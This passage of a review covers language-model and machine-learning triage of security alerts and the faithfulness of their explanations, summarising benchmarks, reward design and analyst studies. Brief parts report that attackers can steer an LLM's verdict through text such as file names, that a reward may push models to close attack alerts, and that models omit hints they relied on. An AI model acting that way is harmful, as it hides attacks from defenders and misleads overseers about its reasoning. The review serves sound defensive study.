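| Label-only model, medium setting | 95.7% | 89.2% | 85.1% | 75.6% |
| Reasoning model, medium setting | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.4% | 74.0% |

At the high setting, the reasoning model recognised about three times as many benign detections as the label-only model in the test week. But the share of closures that were wrong rose from 2.0% to 9.2%.

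The accuracy figures for the general-purpose models imply that about 39% of the detections were benign, or roughly 16,600 in the test week. With that estimate, the percentages translate into these numbers:

| | Benign detections closed | Malicious detections closed |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only model, high setting | 3,600 | 60 |
| Reasoning model, if precision had stayed at 98% | 10,800 | 220 |
| Reasoning model, high setting | 10,800 | 1,100 |
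| Label-only model, medium setting | 12,600 | 1,500 |

The reasoning model would have closed about 1,100 malicious detections in one week, or 4% of all the malicious ones. Not every one would be a missed intrusion, because an intruder may set off several detections and the sensor may already have blocked the activity. The study counts detections, so it can't show how many intrusions would have had all their detections closed.

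The gain in recall from 21.8% to 64.8% is also less impressive than it looks, because the two models had different precision in the test week. At its medium setting, the label-only model recognised 75.6% of the benign detections with a precision of 89.2%, which is 10.8 points more recall and 1.6 points less precision than the reasoning model at its high setting. When both models used the medium setting, the label-only model was slightly better on both measures. A fair comparison would measure the recall of both models at the same precision on the test data.

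Khanna and colleagues attribute the fall in precision to a change in the detections. The classifier was 4.4 points less accurate on these than in validation. The label-only model also lost 6.5 points of precision at its medium setting. There was probably no such loss at the high setting because the model closed only the easiest cases.

The researchers recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration, both of which need new labels. Analysts don't label the alerts a system closes unless the SOC sets some aside for review. In a random sample of 200 closed alerts, an analyst would expect to find about 4 malicious ones at a precision of 98% and about 18 at 90.8%, so a weekly check of that size could have revealed the drop in precision.

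Moving alerts to the front of the queue is safer than closing them, because a mistake takes some of an analyst's time but leaves the alert open. At the high setting for "malicious" verdicts, the reasoning model found 53.0% of the malicious detections, compared with 34.7% for the label-only model. The reasoning model's precision was 98.9%, almost the same as in validation.

### The PowerPoint alert

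One of the test detections reported process injection, a technique in which an attacker runs code inside another program to hide it. The sensor had recorded PowerPoint starting with the option "-Embedding" under svchost.exe, a Windows program that runs background services, and had killed the parent process in response.

The model labelled the detection benign. Its reasoning was that Windows normally starts PowerPoint this way when another program needs it, for instance to display a slide embedded in a document. Its other reasons were that the program was common and that two figures about the detection's past performance were very low. The calibrator gave the verdict a confidence of 0.99, enough to close the alert automatically.

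The explanation is useful because an analyst can check how PowerPoint started. But both performance figures, the detection mechanism's overall accuracy and the share of its detections that analysts confirmed as threats, were 0.0. A simple rule that closes any detection with zeros in both fields would have closed this one without using any information about PowerPoint.

It's unclear from the text whether the model relied on the launch sequence or on the zeros. Changing the two figures to 90 and rerunning the model on the otherwise unchanged record would test this. If the label changed to malicious, the original label depended on the zeros.

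Closing the alert doesn't change the detection rule, so the sensor may kill the parent process again the next time someone opens an embedded slide.

### Counting the attacks that triage loses

In a simulated company, the researcher knows which alerts belong to which attack and can count the attacks whose alerts were all closed. Canale used one of two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite or Gemini 4, to review every alert from the system that adds up risk signals. The model received up to 25 events behind the alert and facts about the people and machines involved, such as a person's team, usual hours and on-call status. It returned a verdict, a confidence score and a list of the events it relied on. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

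Before the models saw the alerts, the system had detected 39 of 73 attacks:

| Triage | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Flash-lite with fixed limits | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but up to 44% of the detected attacks had no alert left.

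The models cited only events from their input, and when the alert concerned a real attack, 56% to 68% of the cited events belonged to it. They still reached the wrong verdict, so checking that an explanation's citations exist isn't enough to show that the verdict is right.

The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. Gemini 4 scored 0.18 and Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same score as always answering 50%.

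The fixed limits in the last row let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score from the earlier stage was below 0.9. These limits kept open 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite would otherwise have dismissed, along with 4.6 more false positives a day.

Canale then built a complete system in which alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts. Across three simulated companies, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those detections depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of those 25, but it lost four attacks in three new simulations.

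The limits account for only part of this result. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, because the system spreads risk to connected people and machines. On the same alerts, removing the limits would have lost four more attacks. The simulation also has unusually many attacks, about 49 a day in a company of 200 people.

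Attackers can write some of the text a language model reads during triage, such as file names and command lines, so they can influence its verdict.

Another of Canale's experiments raises a question about CrowdStrike's training method. Canale trained a small language model on labelled alerts, leaving out some types of attack, and the model closed 36% of the alerts about those types. After reinforcement learning, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. The reward may have caused this increase, because it favoured closing an alert whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. Canale treats this as a hypothesis, since a much larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

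CrowdStrike's reward gives equal credit for every correct label, so answering "benign" has the highest expected reward whenever the chance of an attack is below 50%. The calibrator can hold back doubtful cases, but the researchers did not test types of attack that were missing from the training data, so it's unclear how well it would do that for them.

### Searching for evidence before deciding

Some alerts can't be judged from the record alone. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on network alerts together with the recorded traffic behind them. It reports that GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of 100 alerts in one dataset and 97.1% of 35 in another. The model dismissed two of the 50 attacks in the first dataset and one of the five in the second. Both tests were small, and someone had already selected the evidence.

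In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai and colleagues made the models find the evidence themselves. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs through the security platform Wazuh. The model starts with one alert, chooses what to search for, and then dismisses the alert or passes it to an analyst. The test used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack.

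The researchers compared five common ways of organising the work, all with the model GPT-4.1. In the simplest, the model ran up to three searches and then decided. In another, it used each search result to choose the next search. In a third, it ran three investigations and took a majority vote. The last two added a review, in which the model either criticised its own decision or wrote and answered questions to check it.

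The simplest approach did best, but it still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The approach with checking questions did worst, missing 70.2%, even though it used more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest one.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. When the model chose its searches one by one, it dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which every search returned nothing, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the search covered the wrong period or used the wrong name. Alerts with little surrounding evidence may also be harder to judge, so the comparison doesn't prove that empty searches caused the mistakes.

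Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-criticism corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong. The checking questions corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. In most of the reversals after self-criticism, the model had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to avoid these problems. One language model, the Strategist, chooses the searches and proposes a verdict. A second, the Adversary, receives the evidence and the proposal but not the Strategist's reasoning, and checks for mistakes or gaps. A third, the Judge, decides or requests more evidence. The Judge can dismiss an alert only if there is a positive sign that the activity is benign or the search was sufficiently thorough.

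In one example, a mail account had seven successful logins within three minutes, and the Strategist proposed that a script was attacking it. The Adversary argued against this because there were no failed logins and all seven came from one address inside the network, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert.

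The debate between the models probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time dismissing a benign alert that the Strategist would have escalated. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone found 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system. The debate raised precision from 90.9% to 98.0% but used more than five times as much text.

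A more likely reason is the Strategist's instructions, which include warnings that an empty search doesn't make an alert benign and that an alert is often the only evidence of a scan. Scans produced 223 of the 225 attack alerts. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

### Could a simple rule do better?

The alerts in ALERT-BENCH are easy to separate once the rule that raised each one is known:

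| Rule | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error 400 | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| General network detection | 0 | 275 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| All other rules | 2 | 41 |

Suppose a script passed on every alert from the first two rules and dismissed the rest. It would find 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false positives. The paper's main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

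F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With a precision of 100% and a recall of 97.8%, the script's F1 would be 0.989. AIDA's is 0.958.

The comparison is unfair to AIDA in one way, because choosing the two rules requires knowing the answers. In another company, a broken application could produce thousands of harmless web server errors, and the script would escalate them all. But if a two-line script can win a test, the test doesn't show that a system is good at weighing evidence.

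In a second recording with more varied attacks, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts and reached an F1 of 0.927. This is better evidence that its method generalizes, although both recordings belong to the same collection.

The benchmark is also weak evidence about EDR, because about 97% of the alerts in the main test concern mail logins, web server errors or network traffic. Two alerts come from attempts to gain administrator rights on a machine, which are closer to what an EDR product watches for. AIDA missed one of these two alerts.

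### When the decision rule is in the prompt

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) leaves less to the model's judgement. The system sorts each alert into a workflow, such as one for unusual logins or PowerShell commands. Models assigned to that workflow look up evidence, and a final model applies a decision rule that the researchers wrote into the prompt. For example, removing a login method from an account always counts as actionable, meaning that someone should investigate. An analyst can read the rule and check the evidence against it, much as with the certutil rule.

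CORTEX reached an F1 of 0.78 on actionable alerts, compared with 0.66 for a single model with the same search tools. It took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single model took 45 seconds. Most of its workflows concern cloud services and user accounts, and several of the researchers work for the security vendor Fluency Security.

Wei and colleagues also report that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. They define this rate using non-actionable verdicts that disagree with the correct answer. Read literally, those are real problems that the system dismissed, which makes them missed detections, not false alarms. The paper lists recall on actionable alerts as a measure but doesn't report it, so readers can't tell how many attacks the system would miss.

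A readable rule can still miss attacks. The PowerShell workflow treats a command as actionable only if the model classifies it as malicious and the user is an administrator, so it would not treat malicious code as actionable if an intruder ran it from an ordinary employee's account.

For the deployment script, which an administrator did run, the outcome depends on whether the model classifies the code as malicious. The workflow can look up the user's role, but not whether anyone approved the update. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving language models access to records of approved maintenance and other changes. The model could then compare the script with the planned update instead of relying on the code alone.

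## When is an explanation wrong or misleading?

An explanation can be wrong about the model even when every fact in it is true. If a deployment script is unsigned, encoded and rare, an explanation that lists any of these features will match the telemetry, whether or not the model used that feature. To find out whether the model used a feature, someone has to change that feature in the input and run the model again.

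### Deleting the top features

The most common test of faithfulness removes the feature that an explanation ranks highest, rescores the input, then removes the next one. If the ranking is right, the score falls quickly. Suppose one explanation of the script's score of 0.90 ranks the encoded command first, then the missing signature, then rarity, and another gives the reverse order.

| Features removed | Encoded, unsigned, rare | Rare, unsigned, encoded |
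|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| First two | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Area under the curve | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The area is the average height of the line through the four scores, so a lower area is better. The first ranking has the lowest area of the six possible orders. The second ranking is worse than a random order, which would have an average area of 0.39.

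The opposite test keeps only the top features. The encoded command alone scores 0.35, well below the alert threshold of 0.80. Removing the command stops the alert, but the command isn't enough to cause one, so an explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### The first broad comparison in security

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on four neural networks. Drebin+ and DAMD detect malicious Android apps, Drebin+ from features such as permissions and DAMD from the program's instructions. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker finds vulnerable source code.

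LIME, LEMNA and the version of SHAP in the study need only the model's scores, which they collect for randomly altered copies of the input. The other three methods need access to the network's internals. Gradients measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. Integrated Gradients adds up those responses along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the score backward through the network's layers.

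Besides deletion, the researchers used five criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Only a few features get high relevance | For one app, LRP marked 14 instructions and LEMNA marked 2,048 |
| Stability | Repeated runs give the same top features | Two LEMNA runs on one PDF ranked features very differently |
| Completeness | Every input gets a usable explanation | SHAP gave every feature of a harmless app a value of zero |
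| Efficiency | The explanation doesn't delay the analyst | LEMNA needed about an hour for the largest app |
| Robustness | An attacker can't separate the explanation from the decision | Published attacks affect all six methods |

Averaged over the four networks, the results were:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
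|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 100% | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 100% | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 35% | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 100% | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 29% | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 28% | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, or LIME for people who can't access the model's internals. SHAP ranked last in the deletion test, but that result is for a sampling method used on neural networks and doesn't apply to TreeSHAP.

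The completeness problem mostly affects "benign" verdicts. Methods that alter the input at random need some of the altered copies to change class. Removing features from a malicious app often makes it look benign, but removing them from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. The researchers found that it was sometimes enough for 5% of the copies to change class, but only 31% of the benign apps in Drebin+ reached that level. An analyst who wants to know why a system closed an alert could therefore get an empty explanation, even if the same method explains "malicious" verdicts well.

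### Network alerts and newer malware studies

In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) tested explanations for a neural network that sorts network alerts into "important" and "irrelevant", using real alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology. They compared LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on an alert with its activity on a reference input.

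Their main faithfulness test removes random groups of features and compares each drop in the score with the sum of the group's attributions. For the deployment script, removing the missing signature and the encoded command lowers the score by 0.80, while their SHAP values add up to 0.675. The test repeats this for many groups and calculates the correlation between the drops and the sums, where 1 is perfect.

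| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Largest change between similar alerts | Complexity (lower is better) | Overlap with analysts' features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 3.03 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.47 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.17 | 34% |

DeepLIFT did best on everything except complexity. The last column compares each explanation with five features that the SOC's analysts consider important. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because a model may rely on features that no analyst would choose.

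Integrated Gradients came first in the deletion test by Warnecke and colleagues but last for faithfulness here. The difference between the tests doesn't fully explain this, because Integrated Gradients also came first in a 2023 study that, like this one, correlated attributions with drops in the score. *SoK*, a review by Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues with its own experiments on system logs, PDF malware and images, gave it 0.78, ahead of DeepLIFT with 0.67. The best method seems to depend on the model and the data, so a vendor needs to test explanation methods on its own detector instead of relying on a published ranking.

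The Tallinn results may not apply to EDR because the model's features describe network alerts (for example, how often a signature fires each day) and include no command lines or process trees. The study also provides little evidence about false positives, because the model wrongly marked only 14 irrelevant alerts as important in a test set of 4,000.

Some malware studies leave out false positives. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests explanations only for programs the model classified correctly. Removing the parts an explanation highlighted had a large effect at one level of detail (0.675) and almost none at another (0.030). *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) tests both removing and keeping the highlighted parts, but it compares versions of one model, all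 explained with Integrated Gradients.

In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) propose a more demanding test on Windows files, but they haven't reported results. They plan to compare each explanation method with random attributions and with a single list of important features applied to every file. An explanation that can't beat the fixed list adds nothing about the individual file. They also plan to test whether drift affects explanations by checking if they get worse between the first and last of 12 test weeks.

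### When two explanations disagree

Bhusal and colleagues applied seven attribution methods to one alarm from a model that reads the logs of Hadoop, a system for storing data across many servers. The model raised the alarm on a sequence of ten events. The gradient method, a variant of it and DeepLIFT gave the most weight to the first event, a message about receiving a block of data. Integrated Gradients, LIME and a method that blanks out one event at a time gave the most weight to messages about a task ending. Some methods counted the first event as evidence against the alarm.

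A security expert with more than ten years' experience said the task messages should have ranked highest and the first event shouldn't have been a top choice. That opinion shows which explanation was more plausible, but the model may still have relied on the first event. Removing each event and rerunning the model would be a better way to check whether it did.

The expert who reviewed the PDF explanations would use only the methods that ranked an image-position feature first. Choosing methods this way is risky because, if a model has learned a shortcut, the faithful explanation is the one that looks wrong to an expert.

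Such disagreements are common outside security too. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), practitioners settle these disagreements with improvised rules.

Two explanations can also differ without either being wrong. The encoded command contributes 0.450 to the script's score against one baseline and nothing against another. An analyst needs to know whether both methods used the same baseline before deciding that one has failed.

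### When the same method gives two answers

Explanation methods that rely on random samples can show two analysts different lists of reasons for the same alert, even if the model hasn't changed.

Warnecke and colleagues ran each explanation method three times on the same inputs. On Drebin+, only 26% of SHAP's top ten features matched between runs on average. On DAMD, where an app can have more than 500,000 instructions, LIME's runs shared 2 of the top 50 features and SHAP's shared fewer than one. LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies of the input per explanation. Using more copies should make the results steadier but would take longer.

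Fixing the random seed makes an explanation method repeat its answer, but doesn't make the answer more accurate. Gradients involves no randomness, so it gave identical results every time, but on DAMD it was less accurate than Integrated Gradients, with a deletion area of 0.858 compared with 0.499 (lower is better).

*Extending XReason* (2025), a study of network attacks, also found that SHAP gave identical results when run twice. But SHAP's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14 with those of a formal method, which finds a minimal set of features responsible for the prediction. A perfect match was impossible because SHAP gives a full ranking, while the formal method only separates features in the set from those outside it. Still, the result shows that a repeatable explanation can differ greatly from another method's.

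### Inputs that can't exist

The deletion test can give a wrong answer. Mimicus+ has two features that count JavaScript elements in a PDF. If a test sets one to zero and leaves the other at five, the altered input describes a document that both has and lacks JavaScript. The model was never trained on such a document, so its score may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

Overlapping features can also hide each other's effect on the score. Suppose a model uses both the encoded command and the long random-looking string that always comes with it. Suppose also that removing either feature lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.88, but removing both lowers it to 0.30. Testing them separately would suggest that encoding hardly matters. The test should remove features together when they describe the same thing.

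Interventional SHAP has the same weakness. Mohseni and colleagues measured how groups of features depend on each other in EMBER-2024, a collection of Windows programs. The strongest links were between file headers, digital signatures, imported functions and the tables that locate parts of the file. A deletion test that replaces only one of these groups can therefore describe a file that wouldn't exist.

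It's safer to change the real deployment script, for example by signing it, and score it again. An engineer could also compare it with logged scripts that differ in only one or two features, though for rare behaviour there may be none.

### When a written reason leaves out what mattered

A language model can give a reason that is true, relevant and well argued but had little effect on its verdict. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. The two zeros in the PowerPoint alert could have influenced the verdict as such a hint does, although the model did mention them.

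Some evidence is more positive. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other language models, but it used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. In other cases, a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. The model's reasoning could therefore be least informative for alerts that look easy.

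Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 language models to judge cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. If *A* is the accuracy without it and *B* the accuracy with it, the measure is

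(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% gives a score of 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, because the explanation removed a third of the errors. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models, including stronger ones.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and hit four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated principle was to avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. The data covers health, business and ethics, so the rate of highly misleading explanations could be quite different for security alerts.

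A language model's answer can also mislead when an analyst asks what would have changed its verdict. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that the changes models propose usually reverse the answer but are far larger than necessary. An analyst could conclude that three things had to change when one would have been enough.

### Testing a written reason

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations by deleting parts of the input. GPT-4o classified messages between industrial machines as normal or critical. In a separate step, the same model received its verdict and copied out the parts of the message that supported it. The researchers then reran the classifier on only those parts, and again on everything except them. They also tested a change to the message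 that the model had suggested would reverse the verdict.

They conclude that the cited parts often affected the decision. Each message has only about six short fields, so the important ones are much easier to find than in an EDR alert with long command lines and dozens of events. The method could still work for EDR. For the PowerPoint alert, an engineer could remove the launch option that the model cited and see whether the verdict changed.

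Some studies use "faithfulness" to mean that an explanation matches the facts. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that another language model judged 91.1% of the 2,148 claims in its malware explanations to be supported by the program's code. This check can catch invented facts, but it doesn't show which facts led to the verdict. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compares explanations with descriptions of the real attacks and reports scores between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5. It scores only activity that the models correctly flagged, so it doesn't test how convincing their explanations of false alarms are.

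*MARS* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using a fixed rule, not the language model, to calculate the final score. The model lists claims about a program, each with a category and a severity, and the rule calculates the score from them. An analyst can see exactly how each claim affected the score, but the claims may still be wrong, and the model may produce different ones on another run.

### Deliberately misleading explanations

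People can also manipulate post-hoc explanations. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that someone who controls a model can hide its bias behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. Other researchers have changed explanations by altering the input. Warnecke and colleagues consider such attacks harder on programs than on images, because a small change can stop a program from working. They rated all six explanation methods weak on robustness but said the practical threat was difficult to assess.

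A supplier's explanation of its own model isn't independent evidence that the model is sound, so a SOC also needs results on data that the supplier hasn't seen.

### Repairing a model or closing an attack

A faithful explanation can seem nonsensical because the model is flawed. Explanations of Mimicus+ included the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a PDF, which has no obvious connection with malware. If that feature caused a false alarm, a developer would know what to investigate. But the same feature could appear in the explanation for a malicious PDF, and an analyst would miss an attack by dismissing the alert because the reason made no sense.

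An unfaithful explanation is more dangerous in triage when it is plausible. Suppose an intruder runs a script that connects to an unknown address, and the model gives it a high score because of that connection. The explanation wrongly lists the script's missing signature and rarity as the main reasons. The analyst has seen the company's own deployment scripts raise alerts for those reasons, so closing this alert seems sensible. Bhusal and colleagues warn of this kind of harm when an analyst uses an incorrect explanation to confirm or dismiss an alert. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to check where the script connected and who approved it, even if the explanation mentions neither.

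## Do explanations help analysts decide better?

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still make no difference to the analyst's decision. Suppose an analyst receives the alert about the administrator's deployment script along with its SHAP values. Any of four things might improve:

- **Liking:** the analyst finds the explanation useful or trusts it.
- **Understanding:** the analyst knows why the script scored 0.90, or what actually happened on the machine.
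- **Accuracy:** the analyst reaches the right verdict more often.
- **Speed:** the analyst reaches a verdict sooner.

People can trust a model more without making more accurate decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which 72 people saw a model's confidence scores. They trusted the model more when its confidence was higher, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

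### What practitioners say would help

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners and showed them four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Example | Expected it to help | Had met it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The file contacts servers known to control malware | 15 | 3 |
| Confidence | The file is malicious with 90% confidence | 14 | 7 |
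| Similar examples | The file resembles three known malicious files | 16 | 3 |
| Highlighted history | The same file appeared in earlier attacks | 16 | 4 |

Most of these opinions are predictions about tools the participants had never used. Only two of the 18 participants were security analysts, and seven were managers.

Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right. Highlighted features suit this purpose because an expert can compare them with the features that ought to matter. Nine wanted to understand the event itself, which also required context, such as earlier events on the same machine. Nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand the event.

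Some also wanted advice on what to do next. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's "check engine light", which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. This manager wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but warned that specific instructions are riskier than general explanations. Another manager saw little need for such advice because the SOC already had approved instructions for each type of incident.

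Participants also worried that explanations would create more work. Analysts already investigate an alert before acting, so a long explanation may only add to their reading. One engineer feared that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive.

Participants also criticized rules. They generally found it easier to trace an alert to a rule than to a model's score, but not when the rule was complicated or someone else had written it. One manager described colleagues looking for a rule's author to ask what it meant.

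For *A user-centric approach to explainable AI in a security operation center environment*, Eriksson (2022) interviewed ten people about a real example. They compared a signature-based alert with a neural network alert that came with SHAP and LIME explanations. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) cites Eriksson and Grov's conference paper on this work.

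Most of the ten participants found the explanations useful, and all of them liked a short written summary of how the traffic differed from normal. The raw numbers were less helpful. One participant pointed out that an analyst would not know whether a contribution of 0.18 was high or low. Their ratings of both alerts for clarity and for shortening the analysis were similar. Eriksson did not time the participants or test whether they reached better verdicts.

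Newer work still relies on participants' opinions. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) reports ratings from 15 people and leaves measuring their behaviour to future studies.

### Explanations that analysts rarely opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports what analysts did with explanations at work. The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, added a TreeSHAP display to a tool used by a team of 11. The display listed the ten features that most influenced a model's verdict on a PDF file or a macro (a small program inside a document).

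The researchers logged activity for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The model raised 2,834 alerts, and analysts passed 17 of them on for deeper investigation. Analysts opened an older type of explanation for two of the nine alerts they passed on before the change, and the new type for two of the eight they passed on afterwards.

The study generally gives more information about how analysts used explanations than about whether the explanations helped. According to its abstract, explanations did not improve the accuracy of decisions, but its tables show only whether analysts agreed with the model, not whether they were right. Average handling time for cases in which analysts opened an explanation rose from 85 to 724 minutes, but each average covers only two cases, and one of the later cases stayed open for almost a day. Only one analyst answered the survey about trust. The detailed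 results also leave out the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not pass on, which probably include most of the false positives.

Part of the problem was that the explanations were in a separate program, behind a menu, and some analysts had missed the training. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that they had misunderstood the analysts' job. The model was one of several detectors, which often contradicted each other, and analysts could usually learn more from the file itself than from an explanation of one detector's output.

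The people who maintained the models were more interested. They look for wrong predictions and decide which examples to add to the training data, so they have a reason to ask why a model made a mistake. A list of features may therefore be more useful for repairing a detector than for handling its alerts. In interviews, three of the maintainers said the display also needed to show the model's confidence.

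### Correct verdicts with the wrong reason

If analysts rarely look at the model's reasons, their own reasons matter more to anyone trying to fix a false positive. Moosmann and colleagues tested those reasons in a European SOC by giving 12 analysts six real cases from the SOC's records, the usual tools, and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a false alarm and explain why.

| Case | Official answer | Correct verdicts | Valid explanations |
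|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allows | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to a malware control server | Attack | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated traffic from an unstable Wi-Fi connection | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | Attack | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). They explained 57 of those 60, and by the paper's count, 22 of these explanations (39%) named the true cause. The rows in the table add up to 23, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.

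The result is slightly worse for false alarms alone. Analysts correctly dismissed 41, but gave a valid reason for only 14 (34%). Without the vulnerability scan, which they could identify from the scanner's entry in the SOC's list of devices, they gave a valid reason for 6 of 29 (21%).

This is a problem for tuning because a correct "false alarm" label may come with the wrong reason, so the engineer needs to confirm both. In the developers' case, the true cause was a firewall rule that allows certain traffic from one part of the network. A change based on a vaguer reason, such as "this traffic looks normal", could also silence alerts about the same traffic from other machines.

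The official answer can be uncertain too. Moosmann and colleagues classify the connectivity check as a false alarm because Windows computers routinely make such checks. But in a footnote they say that this machine should never have made one, and they call the alert "a true alarm". If the footnote is right, the nine analysts credited with a correct verdict dismissed a real problem.

The study covered a single SOC and tested explanations written by people rather than software. Some analysts may have known the cause but described it badly, especially since they had only about five minutes per case. Three researchers graded the answers and initially agreed on 82% of their codes.

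Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the list of devices. Software that put the firewall rule or the machine's role next to the alert might have helped, but Moosmann and colleagues did not test this.

Analysts can reach different verdicts on the same alerts. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts reviewed the same queue and escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts. Analysts may disagree less in normal work, because the study's four analysts made 13,798 decisions in what appear to have been eight sessions of about 45 minutes, an average of less than two seconds per alert.

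### Experiments on accuracy and speed

A simple experiment would give one group of analysts an alert and a verdict, and another group the same alert and verdict with an explanation. The recent studies come close to this design, but none isolates the effect of the explanation.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. One style combined a confidence bar with a written reason that participants could open.

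| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

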